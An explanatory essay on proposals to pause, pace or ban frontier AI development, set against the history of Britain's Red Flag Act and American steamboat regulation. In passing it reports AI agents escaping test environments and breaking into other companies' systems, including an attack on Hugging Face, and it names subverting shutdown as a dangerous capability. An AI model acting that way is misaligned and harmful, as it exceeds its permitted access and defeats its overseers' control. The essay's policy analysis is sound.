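# Pausing AI Development and Regulating Before AGI: Regulatory Capture, Enforcement and Whether It Can Work

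## The proposals to slow or stop AI development

Since 2023 researchers, campaigners, politicians and, most recently, the heads of leading AI companies have proposed stopping, delaying or limiting the development of more capable artificial intelligence until people know how to control it. Opponents argue that such rules would come too early, that rivals would ignore them, that nobody could enforce them, and that they would shield the largest companies from competition. As of December 2026 no government has imposed a general pause on AI development or banned superintelligence. The proposals vary widely, from a bill before the US Congress that carries prison terms of up to 20 years to an open letter from the same summer, signed by more than a thousand people in the industry, that would not have stopped any development.

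### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and so do opinions on how close it is. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Building one takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it or do research on it. Developers often measure compute in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations.

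Much of the recent urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark reported that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People still chose which problems to work on, and Favaro and Clark did not think full recursive self-improvement had arrived. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry.

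A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. Either one is precautionary regulation if a government imposes it before anyone has shown the harm, because waiting for proof might be too dangerous. An agreement among companies to pause or pace development is not regulation, and it raises different legal problems.

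### Calls to stop

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about advanced AI in January 2015, before such letters included calls for a pause. The signatories asked for more research into making AI systems robust and beneficial, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, went much further and called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 about a week before. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not arrange it quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems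 "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months is a short time for that much work, and the letter includes no plan in case the protocols are not ready.

By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, thought it far too weak and wanted an indefinite stop. The labs carried on training. The signatories had also quoted OpenAI's own earlier remark that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grew, an idea now called pacing, though the term only caught on three years later.

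The Future of Life Institute's next appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but sought no limits on current models. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no end date and names nobody to judge when either condition is met. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and major public figures from both left and right. The number of signatories has since passed 71,000. A month after the statement, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft of the international agreement that such a prohibition would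 need, to be led by the United States and China.

Politicians took up the idea in 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems. On 10 August the US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, quoted their companies' past promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and told them to pause. On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. (The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim that month.)

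The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and halt "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has rules and a review process for models, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The ban would reach further than the word "superintelligence" implies, because it also covers systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, which a system could do without being smarter than a human.

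### Calls for the means to stop later

Some proposals came from AI companies themselves. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that society and safety research could keep up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that each could verify, but it did not offer to stop alone. A joint pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and an agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. None of this existed, and Anthropic promised research and meetings towards building it.

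On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools, both technical and political, for controlling the speed of automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

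Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names a day later and reproduced a breakdown by employer based on LinkedIn headcounts. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Senior people were heavily overrepresented. Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, was conspicuously missing.

People could sign the letter if they supported preparing for a slowdown, whatever they thought about slowing down now, which reports of "AI insiders" wanting a slowdown miss. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, thought this was partly why it succeeded. The comments he collected show how much the signatories differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required coordinating to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.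 Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, and another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping" at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the wording played down a risk of human extinction. The letter is good evidence that many people at these companies want a slowdown to be possible, but weak evidence about how many would choose one.

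### Calls to pace

By September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (letter on the New York State Assembly website, 2026). They wanted the labs to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability.

Amodei's first essay followed about a week later and proposed three steps. First, AI companies would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access who check that a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does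 not mean halting model training or technical progress". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns the three steps into an outline for legislation. The outline includes required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to build better ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the proposed law would set this period at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Anthropic was also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

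Amodei still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can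 get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Altman's complaint that the 2023 letter was vague about where to pause applies fairly well to this essay too.

| Date | Who proposed it | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute open letter | Nothing; a request for safety research | Not applicable | Nobody |
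| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs did not act |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | Until scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
| November 2025 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Until development can go ahead safely | Member governments, led by the US and China |
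| June 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing yet; later, frontier development, if rivals verifiably stop too | Temporary, length open | Open |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Open; the US would support work on the tools |
| September 2026 | Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders | Superintelligence, and for now all advanced AI development | Ban permanent; pause until a regulator has rules | A new federal agency |
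| September 2026 | Amodei | Nothing outright; progress would slow | Open | Embedded evaluators, then companies and governments together |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days per model | Law; Anthropic keeps to 14 days voluntarily |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI | Progress past an agreed capability limit | Until a lab shows adequate safeguards | Not stated |

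### What "workable" means

People who call a pause unworkable may have different proposals in mind, and an objection to one may not apply to another. A single company can pause tomorrow without a treaty, an inspector or a new law. Favaro and Clark concede this, but argue that such a pause would mostly change who is ahead. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would achieve far more if it held, but making it work requires a good answer to every question below.

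- Is the delay worth having? Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Any delay also postpones whatever good the technology would do.
- Can anyone define the limit? "More powerful than GPT-4" has no unit of measurement attached. Neither does "superintelligence", and a regulator would need to recognise a forbidden system before somebody finished building it.
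- Will rivals hold to it? The economist Christian Catalini put the usual objection to the July letter, quoted by The Next Web: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"
- Can outsiders check? Verification is the means by which parties to an agreement confirm that the others are keeping it. Anthropic considers the problem much harder than for earlier weapons treaties, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats could inherit the lead.
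- Does anyone have the legal power and the money? Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wants governments involved. The agency in the Sanders bill does not exist yet.
- Whom would the rules serve? Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to suit the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Karpf observes that the man proposing to pace the race runs the company that is winning it.

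## The Red Flag Act of 1865 and the argument against regulating early

People who think it is too soon to regulate AI often cite a British law of 1865 that required somebody to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for steam traction engines, about twenty years before anybody built a practical motor car, and its sponsors wanted to get those engines back on the road. The statutes and parliamentary debates support only part of the usual account, in which nervous politicians held back the motor car for thirty years at the urging of railway companies and carriage operators, and Britain lost the industry to France, Germany and the United States. Lindsey (2026) repeats most of that account in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (*Washington University Law Review*) and draws lessons for AI from it.

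### A law for traction engines

A traction engine is a heavy steam engine on wheels that hauls loads along roads or powers machinery in the fields. Parliament first regulated them with the *Locomotive Act 1861*, which required at least two people to drive each engine, and a third if it pulled more than two wagons. The Act limited their speed to 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns. The Home Secretary could also restrict or forbid engines in any district where the local authorities reported danger or inconvenience.

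That last power mattered most. According to the historian John Agnew's 2020 article on the dispute, daytime "Banning Orders" increasingly handicapped farm work from 1862 onwards. Where an order applied, a farmer could not take a steam plough by road from one field to the next in daylight. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never forbidden engines outright, but that in several districts he had confined them to the night, generally from ten or eleven until six or seven in the morning. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, said he would have to give the engines up if he could move them only between midnight and six, because it was very hard to get one into a field in the dark.

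Farmers and engine owners campaigned against the orders, and in March 1865 the Earl of Hardwicke introduced a bill in the Lords. In *Second Reading*, from Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, Hardwicke complained that the orders had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable way of hauling goods, and offered the bill as the remedy. The Home Secretary would lose the power to ban engines, and the size limits for engines without special permission would rise from seven feet wide and 12 tons to nine feet and 14 tons. In return, engines would have to slow to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, and have a crew of three, one of whom would go ahead to warn people with horses.

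The dangers were real, though members disagreed about their size. According to Hansard, Grey told the Commons that there had been fatal accidents, and another member pointed out that engines nine feet wide would be using lanes only twelve or fourteen feet wide. Joseph Henley thought that only well-bred horses had the pluck to go past an engine. Wykeham Martin replied that engines had run through the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident. In the Lords, the Earl of Caithness said he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening a single horse, but he still liked the idea of a man walking sixty yards in front.

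The Commons spent a good deal of time on how far ahead the man should walk. Some members wanted 100 yards, but Sir John Shelley thought that at that distance he might as well be in the next parish. The committee voted by 90 to 32 for a maximum of 60 yards, but the Act as passed makes 60 yards the minimum and adds "a Red Flag constantly displayed", according to the extract in Wikipedia's *Locomotive Acts*. Nobody mentioned a flag in the Commons committee or the main Lords debate, so the Lords probably added it when the bill went to a select committee.

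The bill's fiercest opponents thought it too lenient. The Earl of Carnarvon said it took away some of the most valuable safeguards in the 1861 Act, and in the Commons John Greenwood tried to defeat it at third reading because it would let locomotives onto every kind of road, according to Hansard. The engine owners did not get everything they wanted. Local authorities gained powers of their own, and Agnew lists new orders in Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent before the end of 1865, all keeping engines off the roads for most of the day.

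### The railway and carriage lobby

Lindsey writes that powerful interests in the railway and carriage trades pushed for strict limits, but cites only a 2015 newspaper feature. Wikipedia's article is more careful, reporting that people have claimed this and citing a 1999 book on privatised infrastructure. Nobody spoke up for railways or coach owners in the 1865 debates. This proves little, because lobbyists can work in private, but the lobbying Agnew documents came from the other side, people who wanted to use engines in the daytime.

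The story that railway companies got the Red Flag Act passed may be a memory of an earlier fight. In the 1830s, inventors ran steam carriages for passengers, and one of Walter Hancock's carried 2,980 people on 158 trips in London in a month in 1836. A court convicted an omnibus driver of deliberately driving into one of Hancock's carriages. In 1877 an MP recalled, in Hansard, that the trustees of a toll road near Glasgow had raised their charges to drive off a steam carriage and then covered the road with broken stone, which shattered its wheels daily. The boiler eventually burst under the strain and killed the passengers. Road trustees and rival drivers did these things a generation before the first Locomotive Act, so they don't show who wanted the red flag rule. Railway companies may well have welcomed slow road engines, but a newspaper feature written 150 years later is weak evidence that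 they got the law passed.

### When the flag went

By 1877 road locomotives had improved and the law was out of date. Colonel Chaplin, moving a bill to replace the Acts, told the Commons that the flag was useless and that evidence before a select committee in 1873 showed it frightened horses. Other members cared more about who paid for the roads. One cited a road whose maintenance cost had risen from £23 to £119 a mile because a locomotive had started using it. Chaplin withdrew the bill, but Parliament took up the subject again the next year.

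The *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878*, dated 16 August, ended the flag requirement in England. It replaced the paragraph of the 1865 Act that contained the requirement with one that didn't mention a flag, under which a member of the crew had to walk at least twenty yards ahead and help with horses if necessary. Parliament made a similar change for Scotland that summer. In Hansard's *Second Reading* of the Scottish bill, Lord Denman remarked that nobody would need to go ahead with a flag any more.

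The national requirement for a flag ended in 1878, not in 1896 as Lindsey says. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) gives the correct date and calls 1896 a common mistake. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) says instead that the 1878 Act let local authorities decide whether to require a flag. It also describes how Henry Hewetson, Benz's agent in England, noticed that the Act set no minimum size for the flag and infuriated the police by having his small son carry a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it. Counties could make byelaws about locomotives, so some may still have required a flag after the national rule ended.

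The law still required someone to walk in front of the vehicle, and by the 1890s that requirement alone was a burden on motorists. In January 1896 a constable in Kent saw William Arnold drive past in an imported Benz at about 8 mph, went after him, and told him that three people should have been in charge of it, with one walking in front. The constable did not ask about a flag. Arnold's fines and costs came to more than £4.

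Parliament exempted light vehicles from the earlier Acts later that year. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, as published by vLex, covers vehicles under three tons if they give off no visible smoke or vapour and pull no more than one other vehicle, and lets them travel at up to 14 mph. Heavy engines stayed under the old rules. Motorists celebrated on 14 November with a drive from London to Brighton, and according to a disputed tradition Lord Winchelsea tore up a red flag at the start. National law had not required the flag for eighteen years by then, but the story may explain why so many people associate it with 1896.

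| Act | Vehicles | Minimum crew | Person walking ahead | Red flag | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | All road locomotives | 2 | No | No | 10 mph, 5 mph in towns |
| 1865 | All road locomotives | 3 | At least 60 yards | Yes | 4 mph, 2 mph in towns |
| 1878 | All road locomotives | 3 | At least 20 yards | No | 4 mph, 2 mph in towns |
| 1896 | Light vehicles under 3 tons | No special minimum | No | No | 14 mph or less |

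### Whether Britain lost the car industry

Lindsey reports that commentators have blamed the Acts for a "three-decade delay" that cost Britain its early lead in cars, but adds in a footnote that proving this is beyond the article's scope. In the same footnote, Lindsey cites the 1865 Commons debate as an early example of the complaint, but nobody in that debate mentioned foreign competition.

The law could not have obstructed motor cars for thirty years in any case. By Lindsey's own dates, Benz and Daimler introduced their engines to the public between 1882 and 1886, which leaves at most fourteen years. Both men were German, and Britain had no lead in petrol cars to lose. It did have a traction-engine industry, which grew under the restrictions. Chaplin told the Commons in 1877 that the manufacturers all agreed that use of their machines had risen faster in the past five years than ever before.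 The rules still burdened farmers. In testimony reprinted in *traction engine usage* (2021), the Earl of Ancaster told a later Commons committee that he had used traction engines for twenty years but that the law kept him from using them as much as he wished.

The evidence of harm is better for the last few years of the period. When the government introduced the 1896 bill, its spokesman said that people who wanted to make and use light vehicles in Britain faced obstacles that did not exist elsewhere. This is easy to believe, since few people would buy a car that had to follow a pedestrian. The law very likely held back British car making in the early 1890s. It is much harder to say by how much, because Germans built the first practical cars, and France and Germany would have been ahead for some years anyway. Nobody has established that Britain lost a lead in cars because of the flag, and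 the most recent law review article to repeat the claim contains no attempt to establish it.

### The comparison with AI

Lindsey is arguing against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Critics argued that the bill could slow AI development or drive it abroad to prevent harms that were still speculative. Lindsey uses the red flag to give a similar warning, that lawmakers who know little about a new technology and act on the worst outcome they can imagine will write rules that age badly. If they clamp down "too hard, too early", they may do more damage than the technology would have.

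In the same article, Lindsey argues that AI developers should demonstrate safety before harm occurs. He criticises the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which let manufacturers sell products without proving them safe and required officials to prove a product harmful before removing it. Asking for proof of safety first is hard to reconcile with the warning drawn from the Red Flag Act, because it means the government acts before it has evidence of harm.

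The flag requirement is also a poor example of regulating too early. Parliament already had reports of deaths, complaints from several counties and four years of experience with a milder law. It knew what the harm was and still wrote a rule that looked foolish a generation later, so waiting for evidence of harm does not protect against bad rules.

The comparison is strongest for rules that outlive the technology they were written for. The Act covered any locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so Arnold's Benz came under rules for 14-ton engines. The Act was due to expire on 1 September 1867, but Parliament kept it in force, and by 1877 one MP was complaining about having to pass what was in effect an act of indemnity every year. AI changes much faster than Victorian engines did, so this is a serious worry. But an outdated AI rule can also be too lax. SB 1047, which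 covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a $100 million training cost, would have missed a growing number of powerful models as training got cheaper.

The objection about foreign competition is stronger for AI in one way than it was for cars. Slowing engines in Kent protected horses there, whatever the French were doing. A country that limits its own AI developers gets less protection, because people can use software built abroad to do damage anywhere. That is a problem for a national law such as the Sanders bill if other countries do nothing. It is much less of a problem for the joint pause that Anthropic has in mind, which would start only if the other leading developers stopped too.

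If a traction engine killed someone or broke a bridge, the courts could make its owner pay. One MP said in 1865 that this liability was the public's real security, and Grey added a clause to protect the right to sue. In 1873 another member wanted to hold each driver responsible for his own acts instead of laying down rules in advance, according to Hansard. Liability works as long as somebody is left to sue and the defendant can pay. It would be little use after the kind of catastrophe that supporters of an AI pause fear, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Parliament could also correct its own mistake, as it did in 1878 and 1896, and Britain could build in 1900 the cars it had not built in 1890. If an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, this is a strong reason to treat regulating too early differently from regulating too late. Opponents would say that the argument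 depends entirely on whether that possibility is serious, and that delay also does irreversible harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a treatment.

Another difference is that traction engines became safer as they improved, whereas the abilities that make an AI system more useful can also make it more dangerous. Engines became lighter and quieter, brakes improved, and horses got used to the noise, so each year there was less reason for somebody to walk in front. Cars went on to kill far more people than traction engines had, but that was because there were so many of them. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 could do so because they were more capable than earlier ones. Safety methods may improve quickly enough to offset the added danger, as brakes did, and in that case strict early rules would look as silly as the flag. People who want a pause doubt that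 this will happen by itself.

### Steamboat boilers

The history of American steamboats weighs against the Red Flag Act argument, because there the government was slow to act and a great many people died. Lindsey tells this story too.

By the 1830s steamboats carried much of the trade on American rivers, and their owners competed on speed. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle*, which held the speed record between Cincinnati and St Louis, exploded just after it left a landing in Cincinnati. About 150 of the 260 to 280 people aboard died or went missing. That July Congress passed a law requiring owners to get a certificate from an inspector, who had to decide whether the hull and boilers were sound. The law did not define "sound", and it required "suitable" lifeboats without giving a number. Local federal judges chose the inspectors but had no special knowledge of boilers, and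 most people who did were disqualified from inspecting because they had a financial interest in building them.

The wreck of the *Henry Clay* suggests that the existing inspections were weak. In July 1852 the steamboat was racing another down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats when it was wrecked near New York, and at least seventy people died. Lindsey infers that it had a licence, which would mean an inspector had thought two lifeboats enough. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. It required boilers to be made of listed materials and pass a pressure test with water, pilots and engineers to have licences, and passenger boats to carry a fixed amount of safety equipment. But local officials still enforced the rules, and the law did not ban racing.

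In April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, and probably more than 1,700 died. The crew had talked a reluctant boilermaker into patching a defective boiler, and officials had ignored warnings that the boat was overloaded. Most of this was already illegal. Congress didn't set up a national Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for inspectors, regular inspections and the power to limit passenger numbers, until 1871, 33 years after the first Act. By then the three wrecks alone had killed around 1,900 people.

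The sequence of laws makes their effects look clearer than they are. Lindsey says the 1852 Act undoubtedly made steamboats safer, but gives no accident rates, and cites a collection of disasters published in 1846 for the accidents of 1852 to 1871. The history does show that Congress usually acted after a famous wreck, and that the rules it wrote in a hurry were not very good. The 1838 Act failed because it was vague and nobody competent enforced it, which is nearly the opposite of what went wrong with the Red Flag Act.

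The history of steamboat regulation supports both sides of the debate over regulating AI early. Supporters can fairly say that waiting for a disaster is a bad way to get well-designed rules, and opponents that Congress needed to learn from accidents what to put in them. But after each steamboat disaster, the country could still hold an inquiry and try again. The two sides disagree about whether that will be true of AI.

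### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to say what should change. By the time the consequences are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

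The history of the Locomotive Acts illustrates both halves of the dilemma. In 1865 Parliament could impose almost any rule on a few heavy engines, but it could not have known that the rule would later apply to one-ton petrol cars. In 1877 Chaplin told the Commons that neither the House nor the country would listen to a proposal to ban locomotives from the roads, because they had become a necessity. American steamboats had also become a necessity before Congress passed its first steamboat safety law.

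Collingridge thought the answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, and to keep the technology easy to change for as long as possible. The dilemma can easily be misused as an argument for doing nothing, since it is always either too early to know or too late to act. By Collingridge's standard, a permanent ban is a poor first step, and so is letting a technology spread until nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic and the signatories of the July 2026 letter asked for the means to stop AI development to be built before anyone decides whether to use them, which fits his advice much better.

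A decision that is easy to correct on paper may still go uncorrected. In 1877 the minister responsible for the road locomotive laws told the Commons that he had prepared a bill to consolidate them. He had not introduced it because he thought a highways bill should come first, and there was no time for either.

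## What a delay would buy and what it would cost

When Sanders called on 3 September 2026 for an immediate pause, he quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face that summer. According to Tech Times' *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, and that anyone who wants a pause should be able to explain clearly what it is for.

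Patel would support a pause before AI systems take over AI research if developers used it to make sure that those systems are well monitored, aligned (meaning that they reliably do what their developers intend), and able to align their successors. In December he also endorsed Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (Yedidia, 2026) explains that Patel would start the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public, because a company that doesn't trust a model with customers shouldn't trust it to build the next one.

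The halt in the Sanders bill would last until a new agency had rules in place. That only partly answers Patel, who was asking what would make the AI safer. Supporters of a delay give several answers, which require very different amounts of time.

### What people would do with the time

Amodei would use a delay mainly for alignment research. Doing this research on the weak models of 2023, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Holden Karnofsky disagreed at the time, writing in *We're Not Ready* that researchers could "already learn a huge amount" from the models they had. He also thought the right sequence of pauses and small steps forward could plausibly last for decades. Researchers did learn from the 2023 models, but none of those systems could have carried out anything like the Hugging Face attack, the kind of failure that now worries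 Amodei most.

Amodei asks for an extra year or two, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety work as the companies hope. Nobody has measured how quickly alignment research reduces the risk, so both estimates are largely judgement.

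Another use for the time is diplomacy. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. On this view, a pause of a few months could be worthwhile even if it produced no new research.

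Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants time for labs to improve their security. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview (Patel, 2026), he thinks labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while the labs were still developing it, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Making security the goal gives a pause a fairly clear end point, because outside experts can test it by trying to break in.

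Alignment has no comparable test. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, which is a reason to doubt that one more year would be enough. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if the labs go as fast as they can, and wants the pause to last until both security and alignment are ready. OpenAI's Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), would similarly make voluntary slowdowns depend on establishing "shared safety bars" rather than on a date.

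The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI development needs to stop, not just slow down. He compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei's first essay seemed to him like an offer to slow to 50. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if six more generations of Anthropic's models lead to the point of no return, waiting 14 days after each would delay that point by 84 days.

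The same calculation is more favourable to the 60 to 90 day waits that Amodei wants in law, since six of them add up to 12 to 18 months, about the year or two he asks for. But Häggström deliberately assumed that no progress happens during a wait, and Lifland's modelling of the 60 to 90 day rule gives a delay of only a few months. Häggström still has a simple answer to "pause to do what?" He thinks avoiding the danger is reason enough to pause, just as a driver needs no other plans to justify stopping before going over the edge.

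Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how society should use AI, but it is less clear that a pause would help with this. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, has the headline quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." People may pay more attention once AI is changing their own jobs, but by then there may be less time to deliberate.

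In practice, the answer to Patel's question could be that a company gives its staff other work during a pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that stops frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments on new capabilities, and moves the staff to alignment and product work.

### Medicine, growth and other dangers

The most obvious drawback of a delay is that people would wait longer for whatever good AI can do. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

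If advanced AI eventually prevents many deaths, delaying it by a year means that some people die who would have lived. That number would be lower than 62 million, because even a superintelligence could not save everyone at once. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a pause on building more capable ones.

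The economic cost could also be large. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI might raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. If it did, a one-year delay would leave incomes in each later year of fast growth about 7% lower than without the delay.

Delay also leaves more time for some other catastrophe to happen. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could protect people from other threats to human survival, such as synthetic biology. Delaying it therefore tends to make humanity safer only if the risk from AI is high compared with the combined risk from those threats. People who want a pause generally think it is. They can add that AI may make some of the other threats worse, as Bostrom accepts when he warns that systems just short of AGI could help more people make biological weapons.

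### Hardware overhang

Patel worries that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a global pause. If a rule stops companies from training larger models but factories keep making chips, the largest possible training run keeps growing. If the compute available to a lab doubled every year, the first model after a two-year pause could use four times as much compute as the last one before it, and researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from. People in the field call the unused capacity a hardware overhang. A similar overhang builds up if researchers keep finding better algorithms and save them for later.

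One commenter on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* expects progress to catch up partly after a pause, so that "powerful AI is delayed but crunch time is shortened". Crunch time is the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous, when safety research may be most useful. Shortening it is a real but limited drawback. After the two-year pause, the labs would have roughly the same chips as without it, so they should reach any given capability no sooner, and probably later. An overhang makes a pause worse than no pause only if losing gradual progress does more harm than the extra time does good.

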